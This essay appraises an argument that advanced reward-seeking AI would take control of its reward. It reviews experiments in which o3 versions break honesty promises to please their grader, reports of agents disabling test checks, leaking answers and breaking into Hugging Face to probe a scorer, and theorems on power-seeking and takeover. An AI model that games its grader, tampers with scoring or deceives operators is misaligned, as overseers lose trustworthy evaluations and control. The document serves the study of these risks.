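A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is a high score act alike whenever the scoring is good, so observing ordinary behaviour can't settle the dispute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

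Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They planted these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They then ran each copy about 300 times per condition in a coding environment where it could complete the task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

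| Version of o3 | Promise broken, if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader over the leadership, regardless of which one preferred honesty. It already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty.

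The tendency to side with the grader also rose over training across 14 other coding evaluations, though more in some than in others. When neither of the competing preferences was the grader's, the models' choices changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions simply respond more to whatever the documents contain. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

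These results are strong evidence against any broad claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what gets rewarded. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it seeks a high score only to protect some other goal. The late version of o3 also did what it thought the grader would reward without interfering with the grader, which is quite different from covering the camera. And these versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model behaves this way.

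There is also evidence that agents interfere with their own scoring. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites studies in which agents switched off the checks in a test program, leaked the answers to themselves or falsified intermediate results. The danger grows when agents can rewrite the software they run on, because a change that corrupts the scoring can persist into later versions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

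Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, and three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and would generalize beyond the laboratory. Based on two studies, they judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", which grades the evidence and does not estimate how likely the danger is. Some models in these studies went from simple gaming to tampering directly with their reward, and continued to do so after standard countermeasures. But tampering was rare, and neither study established that it would arise under natural conditions.

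The same review rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". An agent needs some of this knowledge to give the proximal model serious weight. But a more generous scoring method could have changed the rating to "weakly plausible". The o3 experiment is evidence for situational awareness, since the models' behaviour depended strongly on what they believed about their graders. In targeted tests without any planted documents, two versions from the o3 line reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts.

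All this evidence bears mainly on Assumption 1, and somewhat on Assumption 3, since a model that investigates its scorer evidently doesn't treat it as irrelevant. It bears less on Assumptions 2 and 4. Cheating inside a test environment shows that a model could interfere there at little loss, not that a closely watched agent could experiment at little loss or would rationally choose to. The evidence can't confirm Assumptions 5 and 6, because experiments on systems that people can still switch off don't show whether a much stronger system could defeat those people. Negative results would also be limited evidence, since Cohen's claims concern agents more advanced than any that researchers have tested. Uuk and colleagues similarly write that their review doesn't disconfirm the theoretical arguments.

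### Agents that wouldn't run the experiment

Cohen considers Assumption 2 the most likely to fail, partly because of his own pessimistic agent, which judges each action by its worst plausible outcome. In an invented example, all the agent's plausible models predict a reward of at least 0.5 if it continues as before. Covering the camera is new, so at least one model predicts a reward of 0, and the agent leaves the camera alone. An ordinary agent would weigh that possibility against the chance of a reward of 1.

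An agent this timid would never learn much by itself, so it needs its human mentor. Over time it learns that the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster, and it comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. Its behavior beyond that depends on how pessimistic it is. It experiments if it isn't pessimistic enough, and only does what the mentor would have done if it is too pessimistic. Cohen told Hear This Idea that Marc Rigter's research had independently produced a practical design of this kind. One neural network chooses actions to raise the expected reward, while another is trained to model the world in a way that lowers that reward but still fits past data. The researchers tested the design on learning from fixed datasets. Cohen finds it plausible that a scaled-up version would be both safe and superhuman, but the researchers tested nothing close to that.

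Cohen would prefer people to build systems that only imitate humans, a view he developed in a 2025 paper. No human has ever taken over the world, so a system that did would be making an obvious error of imitation. In a paper from the same year, Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, are less comfortable with imitation. A system that imitated ordinary human motives, including self-preservation, could run many copies of itself that exchange information far faster than people can. It might be dangerous even if each copy behaved much as a person would.

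A quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, lies between imitation and optimization. It imitates a person, but only the best fraction q of what they might do, such as the best 1%. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If the person would take some drastic action with probability one in a million, a 1% quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in ten thousand.

This bound assumes an exact imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor assigns small probabilities to many actions because it can't rule them out. If each gets one in a million and the quantilizer keeps only the best trillionth, the bound no longer restricts the agent, which can take whichever of these actions has the highest expected reward. Cohen has worked on an imitator that avoids this by leaving the doubtful probability unassigned and requesting more demonstrations.

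When developers train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for straying too far from the text-predicting model they started with. This might protect people by accident, since Cohen accepts that it could make Assumption 2 false. But he noted in 2022 that OpenAI chose the strength of the penalty to get the best performance, and he predicted that developers would rely on the penalty less as reinforcement learning improved.

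Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, and the best objection to it is that much useful work might resemble chess in this respect. AlphaFold, for example, needs no information about computers to predict the shapes of proteins. If developers could divide the economy's problems into small artificial worlds like this, the proximal model would be of little use to any of the agents. Cohen replies that finding such problems takes human insight, and that an AI strong enough to be dangerous could find them better than its developers, who would then have little reason to confine it to one. He also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of ready-made models of the real world, as they already do with language models, and such an agent's world model would include cameras from the start.

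His other defence of Assumption 3 is that dismissing reasonable hypotheses without evidence is dogmatism, which makes agents less competent in general. This argument works against a general habit of dismissal but is weaker against a bias against only the proximal model. Such a bias wouldn't hurt the agent's performance as long as reward matched what the designers wanted, so the pressure to perform well wouldn't remove it. But nobody has shown how to instil this bias in an agent that otherwise reasons freely about the physical world.

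Short-horizon agents violate Assumption 4, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation. They can still learn from all their past episodes while caring only about reward in the current one. But they don't plan for the long term, which Cohen expects many developers to want. Careful monitoring might also ensure that every experiment loses the agent a lot of reward, but the operators would have to block all the experiments that don't, including those they hadn't thought of, and Cohen doubts that they could.

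An agent that stops observing reward can't run the experiment, and instead divides its efforts between the distal and the proximal model. Cohen places three existing proposals in this class, and thinks Tom Everitt's is the most likely to work as intended. Everitt's agent bases its beliefs about its goal on the rewards it would have seen if it had followed some policy known to be safe. The safe policy never covers the camera, so the agent never learns that the proximal model is right. However, the agent can't fully refine its understanding of the goal while acting usefully. Cohen expects learning on the job to be so valuable that few developers would give it up without a good reason.

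Many deployed language models already act without receiving further rewards. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is no safeguard, because an agent that understands how it was trained can infer that a high value in a certain memory location caused every past success, and act on that inference without testing it. But by Cohen's own reasoning, those successes fit the distal model equally well. An agent that couldn't test which model was right should therefore still give some weight to what its designers wanted, unless it had another reason to prefer the proximal model.

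Everitt and his colleagues also proposed agents that judge every possible future by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, since it would judge the results by the old one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as one of the conditions that remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen objects that the agent could still tamper with the function's inputs. If it computes reward from a camera image, it has an incentive to produce an image that scores highly. Everitt's remedy for this requires the agent to start with a correct model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

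### Could an agent win?

One of Cohen's interviewers objected that large, well-organized groups have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard. But his definition of "sufficiently advanced" covers only agents that could do it, so the objection is less about Assumption 6 than about whether anyone will ever build such an agent. Cohen thinks it extremely unlikely that building one is impossible in practice, though he finds it plausible that it could take another 80 years.

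Bengio and colleagues add a reason to think defenders would be at a disadvantage even with comparable AI. AI might quickly design a vaccine against an engineered disease, for example, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months. This makes Assumption 6 more plausible for an agent that can choose where to attack. It has less bearing on whether the agent could afterwards keep its computers supplied with power and spare parts without human help, which it would need to do to secure its reward for the long term.

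The clearest case against Assumption 5 is Cohen's agent in a sealed room, where sensors end the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent might still flatter or deceive the operator to get better ratings, but it has no reason to send the operator out on an errand whose results would come too late to count. The drawback is that the agent can help the world only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room. Cohen thinks the setup would be "a bit of an ordeal" and doesn't expect it to become common unless the law requires containment.

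### How Cohen gets to 39%

The essay answers a question from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund that offered the prize. Cohen understood the question to be how likely AI is to ever cause an existential catastrophe, given that someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. He lists the ways humanity could survive and gives each a credence.

| Route to survival | Cohen's credence |
|---|---|
| Governments everywhere that matters ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
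| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using ordinary weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using a very advanced AI that breaks an assumption | 13% |
| Hardly anyone ever runs such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Careless developers run them, but every one of the agents breaks an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

The remaining 39% is his lower bound for catastrophe. He calls the total optimistic because the credences are generous and because adding them treats the routes as mutually exclusive, which gives the largest total the credences allow.

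Some of the figures are generous, including those for the first route. Cohen estimates the chance that each of twelve countries or blocs would pass a suitable law, from 50% for Saudi Arabia and Israel to 90% for the EU. Cohen also gives a 50% chance that one prominent researcher would find no acceptable place to continue. If these were independent, the chance of all thirteen would be about 0.1%. Cohen puts it at 30%, optimistically assuming that countries would largely act together, and then lowers it to 20% to allow for enforcement failures.

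Cohen gives the fourth route only 3% because it requires that fewer than ten people, companies or AIs ever run such agents without guarding against the danger he describes. He doubts that safety research would protect them by accident, since he thinks most proposals leave the agent with an incentive to take over its reward. If a person must approve every action, for instance, the agent has to find actions that look harmless, but it already had to do that. Even if everyone who fears catastrophe avoided the assumptions, Cohen estimates that the total chance of survival would rise by only 2 percentage points.

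Adding the credences also makes a large difference. The second and third routes exclude each other as he defines them, so together they come to 28%. If the others are independent of these and of one another, the chance that all of them fail is

0.80 × 0.72 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 50%

With the same credences, then, the probability of catastrophe is 50% if the routes are independent, and 39% if they never overlap.

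The last route is the only one that depends on whether the assumptions are true of agents that nobody has designed to break them. The other four come to 51%, so every extra point on the last takes a point off the lower bound:

| Credence that every careless agent breaks an assumption | Lower bound for catastrophe | Catastrophe if the routes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Cohen) | 39% | 50% |
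| 14% | 35% | 48% |
| 30% | 19% | 39% |
| 49% | 0% | 28% |
| 90% | 0% | 6% |

At 14%, the bound has already fallen to the 35% in the essay's title. At 49%, it is zero, so the calculation no longer establishes any minimum risk, but this doesn't show that people are safe.

Whether 49% is reasonable depends on what could make every careless agent break an assumption. Chance alone is unlikely to do so if there are many agents. If each had a 90% chance of breaking one, independently of the rest, the chance that all would do so is 35% for ten agents and less than 0.01% for a hundred. The cause would have to be some general fact about how people build agents. Turner and Pope's claim is the obvious candidate, because if it held for every practical training method, it would apply to nearly all the agents. Someone who gives that strong version even odds would already have to give up Cohen's lower bound.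 The results on o3 make the strong version harder to believe, though they don't show whether such models would ever go from pleasing a grader to replacing it.

Cohen counts every agent that breaks an assumption as harmless, which could understate the risk if Pope is right that agents indifferent to reward might still want control of the button. But he could overstate the risk by treating everyone's death as certain whenever the assumptions hold, since several are stated only as "likely" and the derivation needs premises that aren't on the list. If catastrophe follows from the assumptions with a probability of 90%, the lower bound falls from 39% to about 35%, and at 70% it falls to 27%.

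## Versions in which the conclusion is proved as a theorem

The 2022 derivation needs several premises that are missing from its list. A formal proof should leave less room for such gaps, because a missing premise shows up as a line that doesn't follow from the lines before it. Marklund and colleagues proved a related conclusion in March 2026. In their model, the trouble comes from errors in the reward itself and the agent never has to cover a camera, so their theorem is not a formal version of the 2022 argument.

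### An agent that knows everything except what people want

Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. Rewarding an agent for curing cancer is consequentialist, whereas training it to copy a doctor's actions is not. Their model has three main parts:

- The true reward, r\*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences.
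- The proxy reward, r̂, is what the agent maximizes. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The environment, ρ\*, determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, which is a complete rule for how to act. The agent knows ρ\* perfectly when it chooses its policy.

The agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The expected true reward of that policy, V̂, is an average over the preferences the designer might have and the environments the agent might face.

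To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximizes a reward function chosen without knowledge of either. They illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly generated function of its camera images, it rearranges the world into whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like the world people live in.

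Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that V₀ is well above V̄ and place the safety threshold, V†, between the two. Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model by assumption. Because the threshold can't be higher than V₀, the best uninformed policy never counts as catastrophic. They think the assumption is realistic because, as the robot illustrates, doing great harm usually takes competence.

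### The main theorem

The theorem has two main conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed, so every outcome starts with the same chance of being good. The true rewards must also be independent of what the environment makes possible, so learning what the agent can achieve reveals nothing about what the designer wants. Under these conditions, if V̂ is at least V†, then

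I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the designer's preferences. Whatever the designer uses to convey those preferences, such as a record of human choices, must be at least about this long. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent that knew the environment and aimed at that outcome would bring it about, averaged over environments. The symbol σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best uninformed reward function. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two biased coins are:

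d(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Catastrophe follows from the contrapositive of the theorem. If the designer supplies fewer bits than the right side requires, the expected true reward must be below the threshold.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case, filled in here with invented numbers. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Only 1% of outcomes are safe, and only one outcome in 1,000 is attainable in the environment. But 95% of policies lead to safe outcomes. (There are infinitely many policies and outcomes, so this is possible even if every policy leads to a different outcome.) Then V₀ is 0.95, V̄ is 0.01, and the threshold can be 0.9.

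Now suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which one. The agent will find the attainable group and bring about its outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the designer needs the top-ranked outcome to be safe in about 90% of the groups. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe ones in another, so the designer has to supply information about each group separately. This takes at least d(0.9 ‖ 0.01) ≈ 5.5 bits per group, or about 5,500 bits in total.

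The same formula gives the best that the designer can hope for with less information:

| Bits the designer supplies | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 60% |
| 5,500 | 90% |

A policy picked at random is safe 95% of the time. That high share doesn't make the capable agent any safer, because the agent starts from its goal and finds a policy that achieves it, however unusual that policy is.

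### Whether the required information is prohibitive

In the toy case, 5,500 bits is less than 700 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. Whether it is depends on how large the two factors on the right side are in practice, and Marklund and colleagues estimate them informally.

In the energy-grid example, an outcome for the coding agent is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might need a contingency plan that covers millions or billions of outcomes.

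The terabyte figure doesn't follow from the theorem. The information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, it takes about 6.6 bits to pick one, even if its full description fills a terabyte. To need a terabyte, only about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion could be safe. Records of safe outcomes may well be that rare among all possible sequences of data, since nearly all of those are gibberish. But the theorem requires every outcome to start with the same chance of being good, which rules out outcomes already known to be gibberish.

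The size of the contingency plan depends on how far the agent can generalize from one outcome to another. The second theorem loosens the independence condition by sorting outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, while different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same except that p is now the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the designer, but only for the special case where the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

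The special case greatly changes how much information the designer needs. Suppose each cell in the toy example contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, the designer still needs about 5,500 bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that a cell contains at least one attainable outcome is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the requirement drops to about 9 bits. A cell such as "the grid runs normally" contains a vast number of records that differ in unimportant ways, and it may be easy to bring about one of them even if almost any particular one is impossible. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work. Until then, the claim that safe objectives require a prohibitive amount of information is supported by an argument in prose, as are the steps of the 2022 paper.

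### Agents outside the theorem

Their third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that limits how far it departs from the best uninformed policies, similar to the penalty on chatbots that stray from their original text-predicting model. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some amount of optimization with which this agent does better than V₀. The theorem requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward mixed with noise, and the expected true reward rises as the agent begins to optimize it. The proof doesn't establish at what point the true reward starts to fall again, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide how much optimization is safe.

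Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to objectives of the kind AI developers currently produce, but this leaves open whether the resulting systems pursue those objectives. Developers often train a model with rewards and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, at which point it is no longer explicitly optimizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when such systems are safe. The theorem therefore doesn't help settle the dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward, which concerned Assumption 1 in the 2022 argument. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that keep learning what the designer wants, for example by asking about outcomes they are unsure of.

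### Whether agents pursue power by default

In the 2022 argument, the goal that leads to takeover is reward. An older line of argument, known as instrumental convergence, holds that almost any goal would lead there, because power is useful for achieving almost anything. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), theorists turned to formal proofs because informal arguments had failed to persuade sceptics. In the best-known proof, published in 2021, Alex Turner and several co-authors showed that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

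Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to such theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025) responded in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with a more general treatment that doesn't assume the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over time.

Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of utilities, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. He calls the result a random agent.

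Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways and asks how reliably a random agent would choose whichever of two paths gives it more power.

| The more powerful path offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery on the other path, and more | More often than not |
| A range that extends beyond the other path's in every direction | Almost surely |
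| Every lottery on the other path, and more, once someone relabels the outcomes | At least as often as the other path |
| A range that extends beyond the other path's in every direction, once someone relabels the outcomes | More often than not |

Suppose the outcomes are coffee, tea and water. One path leads to a choice between coffee and tea, and the other leads to tea. Agents that prefer coffee to tea take the first path, and the rest choose at random because they can get tea either way, so 75% of random agents take the first path (ignoring ties between drinks). If the second path leads to water instead, the first still offers more power after relabelling, but the one-third of agents that like water best take the second.

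Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate more specific claims, such as the claim that most agents would want to survive. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. He also shows that an agent will risk a bad outcome to gain power that extends its range in every direction, if the risk is small enough.

Exact definitions also help readers catch and repair small mistakes. Tarsney compares a choice between two outcomes with a coin toss between two others to show that the last relation in the table doesn't make the choice certain. But the example doesn't fit his definition, because the mixtures of two outcomes form a line, which doesn't extend in every direction when there are four outcomes. Adding small probabilities of the other outcomes, which the agent can adjust on the more powerful path, repairs the example,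 and the result still holds.

### Where the power theorems stop

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. In a version of his example with ten outcomes, one path lets the agent eliminate an outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it on the first path and has a 92% chance of avoiding it on the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it on the first path and a 25% chance on the second. Which path more agents choose depends on how many outcomes agents tend to like, and the three assumptions about random agents leave that open.

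This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation has a higher expected utility for any agent, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney adds that if future agents live in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things they want, his results may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

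He doesn't prove that seeking power means disempowering others. If everyone in a group ordering a pizza would defer to any suggestion, each member has absolute power over the toppings without taking it from the others. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will resemble randomly generated ones, or that aligning those agents will be hard.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to seize it from humanity. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power far enough, and with little enough concern for the consequences, to permanently disempower humanity. Tarsney's theorems partly answer this objection, since they concern what agents choose and not only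 what would be useful to them. But they apply only to agents whose goals are random, and most of the guarantees concern choices in which the agent gives up nothing to gain power.

### What a model must contain to be informative

Both proofs use very abstract models. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need to test an argument for human extinction. They begin with a dispute about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still settle this dispute, but it must include the Moon's motion.

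They apply this method to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument they examine has four steps: people will specify their values imperfectly, an agent with the wrong goal will have reason to disrupt its environment for resources, extreme disruption will kill people, and a powerful agent will get around any restrictions on it. For each step, they derive a condition that a model must meet to help evaluate it. For instance, a boat-racing game in which the boat can crash contains nothing that could represent extinction. They add a fifth condition, that someone must have designed or chosen the model mainly because it is reasonably accurate. They say rigorous proof also requires that outstanding experts be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and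 show that those strategies are near-optimal.

The two formal papers meet these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Marklund and colleagues | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that people care about are not basic units of the model | Partly: values are hard to specify, but each outcome simply has a value | No: human values don't appear |
| The agent can dismantle almost any part of the environment | No: outcomes have no parts | No: outcomes have no parts |
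| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Only as outcomes with a low value | No |
| The agent has a way around restrictions, such as copying itself or using dynamics its designer didn't know about | Yes: the designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment | No |
| The model aims at reasonable accuracy | Yes, apart from the toy case | Yes for rational choice, but not for extinction |
| Experts can find near-optimal strategies | Yes in the toy case | Yes, by working backwards through the tree |

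Tarsney's paper doesn't try to prove anything about extinction, so its low score is not a criticism. The score does mean that nobody can test this argument for extinction using his results alone. The 2022 paper describes in prose most of what both models omit, such as a camera that the agent can cover and operators who can switch the agent off.

Kovarik and colleagues point out that each of their conditions makes a model more complex, and that a model meeting them all might be too complex for rigorous proof. Experiments may not be able to replace proof, because they might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that extinction caused by AI "might be a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods".

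The last row of the table points to a way around this difficulty. Marklund and colleagues' general theorem covers every environment that meets its conditions, however complex, and they don't have to find the best strategy in any of them. Proof is therefore possible without a tractable model of the world. But applying the theorem to the real world requires showing that it meets the conditions, which is about as hard to do rigorously as modelling the world.

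Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a simpler model. The two theorem papers seem to address two such parts, imperfectly specified values and the reasons for seeking resources and power. But their results can't be combined as they stand, because Tarsney's agents have random goals, and a proxy that carries even a little information about human preferences is not random in his sense. To chain the theorems, someone would first have to prove a version of Tarsney's results for partly informed goals.

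### Where the papers have appeared

The papers by Marklund and colleagues, by Tarsney, and by Kovarik and colleagues are preprints, and none names a journal or conference that has accepted it. The last contains no proofs. In a forum post, also titled *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik and colleagues describe it as a "philosophy-venue version" of their ideas, with the mathematics left out. The semi-formal argument of 2022 appeared in *AI Magazine*. Theorems in this area do get published, such as Turner and his co-authors' power-seeking theorem, which appeared in 2021 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Three manuscripts, the newest from March 2026, are too few to show whether proofs make an argument of this kind easier or harder to publish.

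## What peer review at AI Magazine checked, and how the result was reported

The 2024 author guidelines on *AI Magazine*'s *Submissions* page describe "complex or extended mathematical formulae or proofs" as inappropriate. Authors must avoid jargon and write so that people in other disciplines can follow the whole text. They must also replace any variable with a hat, such as the r̂ in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. The 2022 paper's semi-formal argument is probably about as formal as the magazine's style allows.

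### What the magazine publishes and who decides

AAAI, the association that publishes *AI Magazine*, sends it to all its members four times a year. According to the magazine's *About the Journal* page, the editors choose articles that appeal to people working across AI and want little technical content. They mainly look for expository articles on the state of the art, but they also take original articles on theory. Authors pay nothing to publish, according to the *Information For Authors* page, so the publisher earns no fee by accepting a weak paper.

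K. Brent Venable and Odd Erik Gundersen became editors-in-chief of *AI Magazine* in 2021, the year before the paper appeared. Their *Letter from the Editors* described the magazine as a place where senior researchers can debate controversial topics more freely. They also wanted it to publish personal views on AI's social, political, ethical and economic aspects, after "a thorough review in terms of scientific soundness".

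The editors promised to check soundness, but it is less clear what the check involves. The magazine's public instructions don't specify how many referees there are, what questions they answer, or whether they know who wrote the manuscript. The passage on quality is about copyediting, figures and the format of references.

AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) adds a little, though it is later than the 2022 paper and also covers conferences. Editors make the final decision and "may confer" with reviewers. Reviewers must judge only the intellectual content, give reasons for their conclusions, and keep their reports and any discussion of the decision confidential. No referee's report on the 2022 paper appears to be public, nor does any editor's account of why the magazine accepted it, so any explanation of the acceptance is an inference.

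### How stated assumptions could help a referee

A referee who thinks advanced AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can still recommend the paper, because it claims only that catastrophe probably follows from six assumptions. The referee might think Assumption 3 is false, for example, and would only have to judge whether the conclusion follows and whether that is worth knowing. If the paper simply predicted that AI would kill everyone, the referee would have to be persuaded or recommend rejection.

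Stating the assumptions also makes the argument easier to check. To test whether Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the camera, a referee can look for an agent that satisfies all four and still leaves the camera alone. A short-horizon agent might seem to be one, but the authors can answer that it violates Assumption 4. Without the list, the referee and the authors would probably argue about whether anyone will build agents that look further ahead, which neither can settle.

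The list of assumptions can make the paper useful even to a sceptic. Cohen and his co-authors included a section on designs that might violate one of the assumptions, such as short-horizon and pessimistic agents. An engineer can use that section without a view on how likely catastrophe is.

There is some evidence that the referees didn't check the list very thoroughly. The derivation needs several premises that aren't on it, including the one about energy, and Cohen noticed only after publication that the argument requires the experiment to be possible as well as cheap. Either the referees missed these gaps or they didn't consider them serious enough to insist on a change. Letting them pass would be understandable at a magazine that asks authors to keep technical content to a minimum.

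### Other reasons for accepting the paper

The authors' standing may have helped. Hutter was a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at the Australian National University, and Cohen and Osborne were at Oxford. AI Magazine requires authors to include short biographies with their submissions, so the editors know whose work they are reading, though the referees may not.

The magazine's scope may also explain the acceptance, since editors who want a forum for controversial topics have a reason to accept a paper about human extinction whatever its logical form.

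The idea that an agent might interfere with its reward was also familiar by 2022. Tom Everitt and his co-authors had already analysed agents that tamper with the inputs to their reward function, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had written books arguing that advanced AI could threaten humanity. A referee who knew this literature wouldn't have needed much persuading on that point. Earlier authors had argued that catastrophe is possible, and Cohen claimed to go further by showing that it is likely under the stated conditions.

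Luck probably plays some part in any decision of this kind. *Peer Review (2024)*, a post on a blog about computational complexity, calls the question of what a paper contributes to its field "almost entirely subjective". It also argues that large conferences can't review consistently, citing one with more than 13,000 submissions for 3,500 places. Inconsistency should be less of a problem at a quarterly magazine, but judging a paper's contribution is still subjective there.

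These explanations could all be true, and the public record isn't enough to establish which ones are. That would take something like the referees' reports, or a comparison with similar papers that the magazine rejected. The explicit assumptions probably helped, since they reduce what a sceptical referee has to accept, but how much they helped is unknown.

### The dispute over "certified as valid"

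In his 2022 essay, Cohen used the paper's acceptance to persuade people to read on. He called the paper the only peer-reviewed argument that an AI catastrophe is likely, and wrote that it had been "certified as valid by professional computer scientists". He added that they were obviously not just deferring to the effective altruism community.

One commenter replied that this claim made them not want to continue. They found it misleading rather than arrogant, because peer review doesn't certify validity even at more rigorous venues. They also thought leading with peer review was a bad sign, and compared it to a machine learning paper calling its method "competitive" with the best existing one, which usually means the authors tried to beat that method and failed. Cohen said he only wanted to give busy readers quick evidence that the argument wasn't "a shambles".

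Cohen then said that peer reviewers aim to certify that arguments are valid, though they sometimes certify invalid ones by mistake. A critic answered that, as a first approximation, reviewers certify that the author isn't "an obvious crank" and that people in the field would find the argument interesting.

Cohen offered to bet on a survey of academic computer scientists. It would ask whether they recommend only papers that appear both valid and interesting, and whether they would rather accept a valid but slightly dull paper than an interesting one whose analysis doesn't fully support its conclusions. The critic declined, comparing this to asking members of a religion whether they are more virtuous than other people. Even if Cohen had won, the survey would have shown referees' intentions without measuring how well they carry them out.

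The critic also gave three reasons for thinking that review doesn't ensure validity.

- **Retractions.** Everyone makes mistakes, including referees, yet journals rarely retract papers, so many mistakes must survive. Cohen replied that the critic would surely have counted frequent retractions against peer review as well, and that referees get the first chance to catch an error, before there is anything to retract. The critic then added that journals seldom retract even papers that the field knows to be wrong. If so, the retraction rate is a poor guide to how many errors referees miss, and the critic needs some other measure. They pointed to studies of replication, but from other fields.
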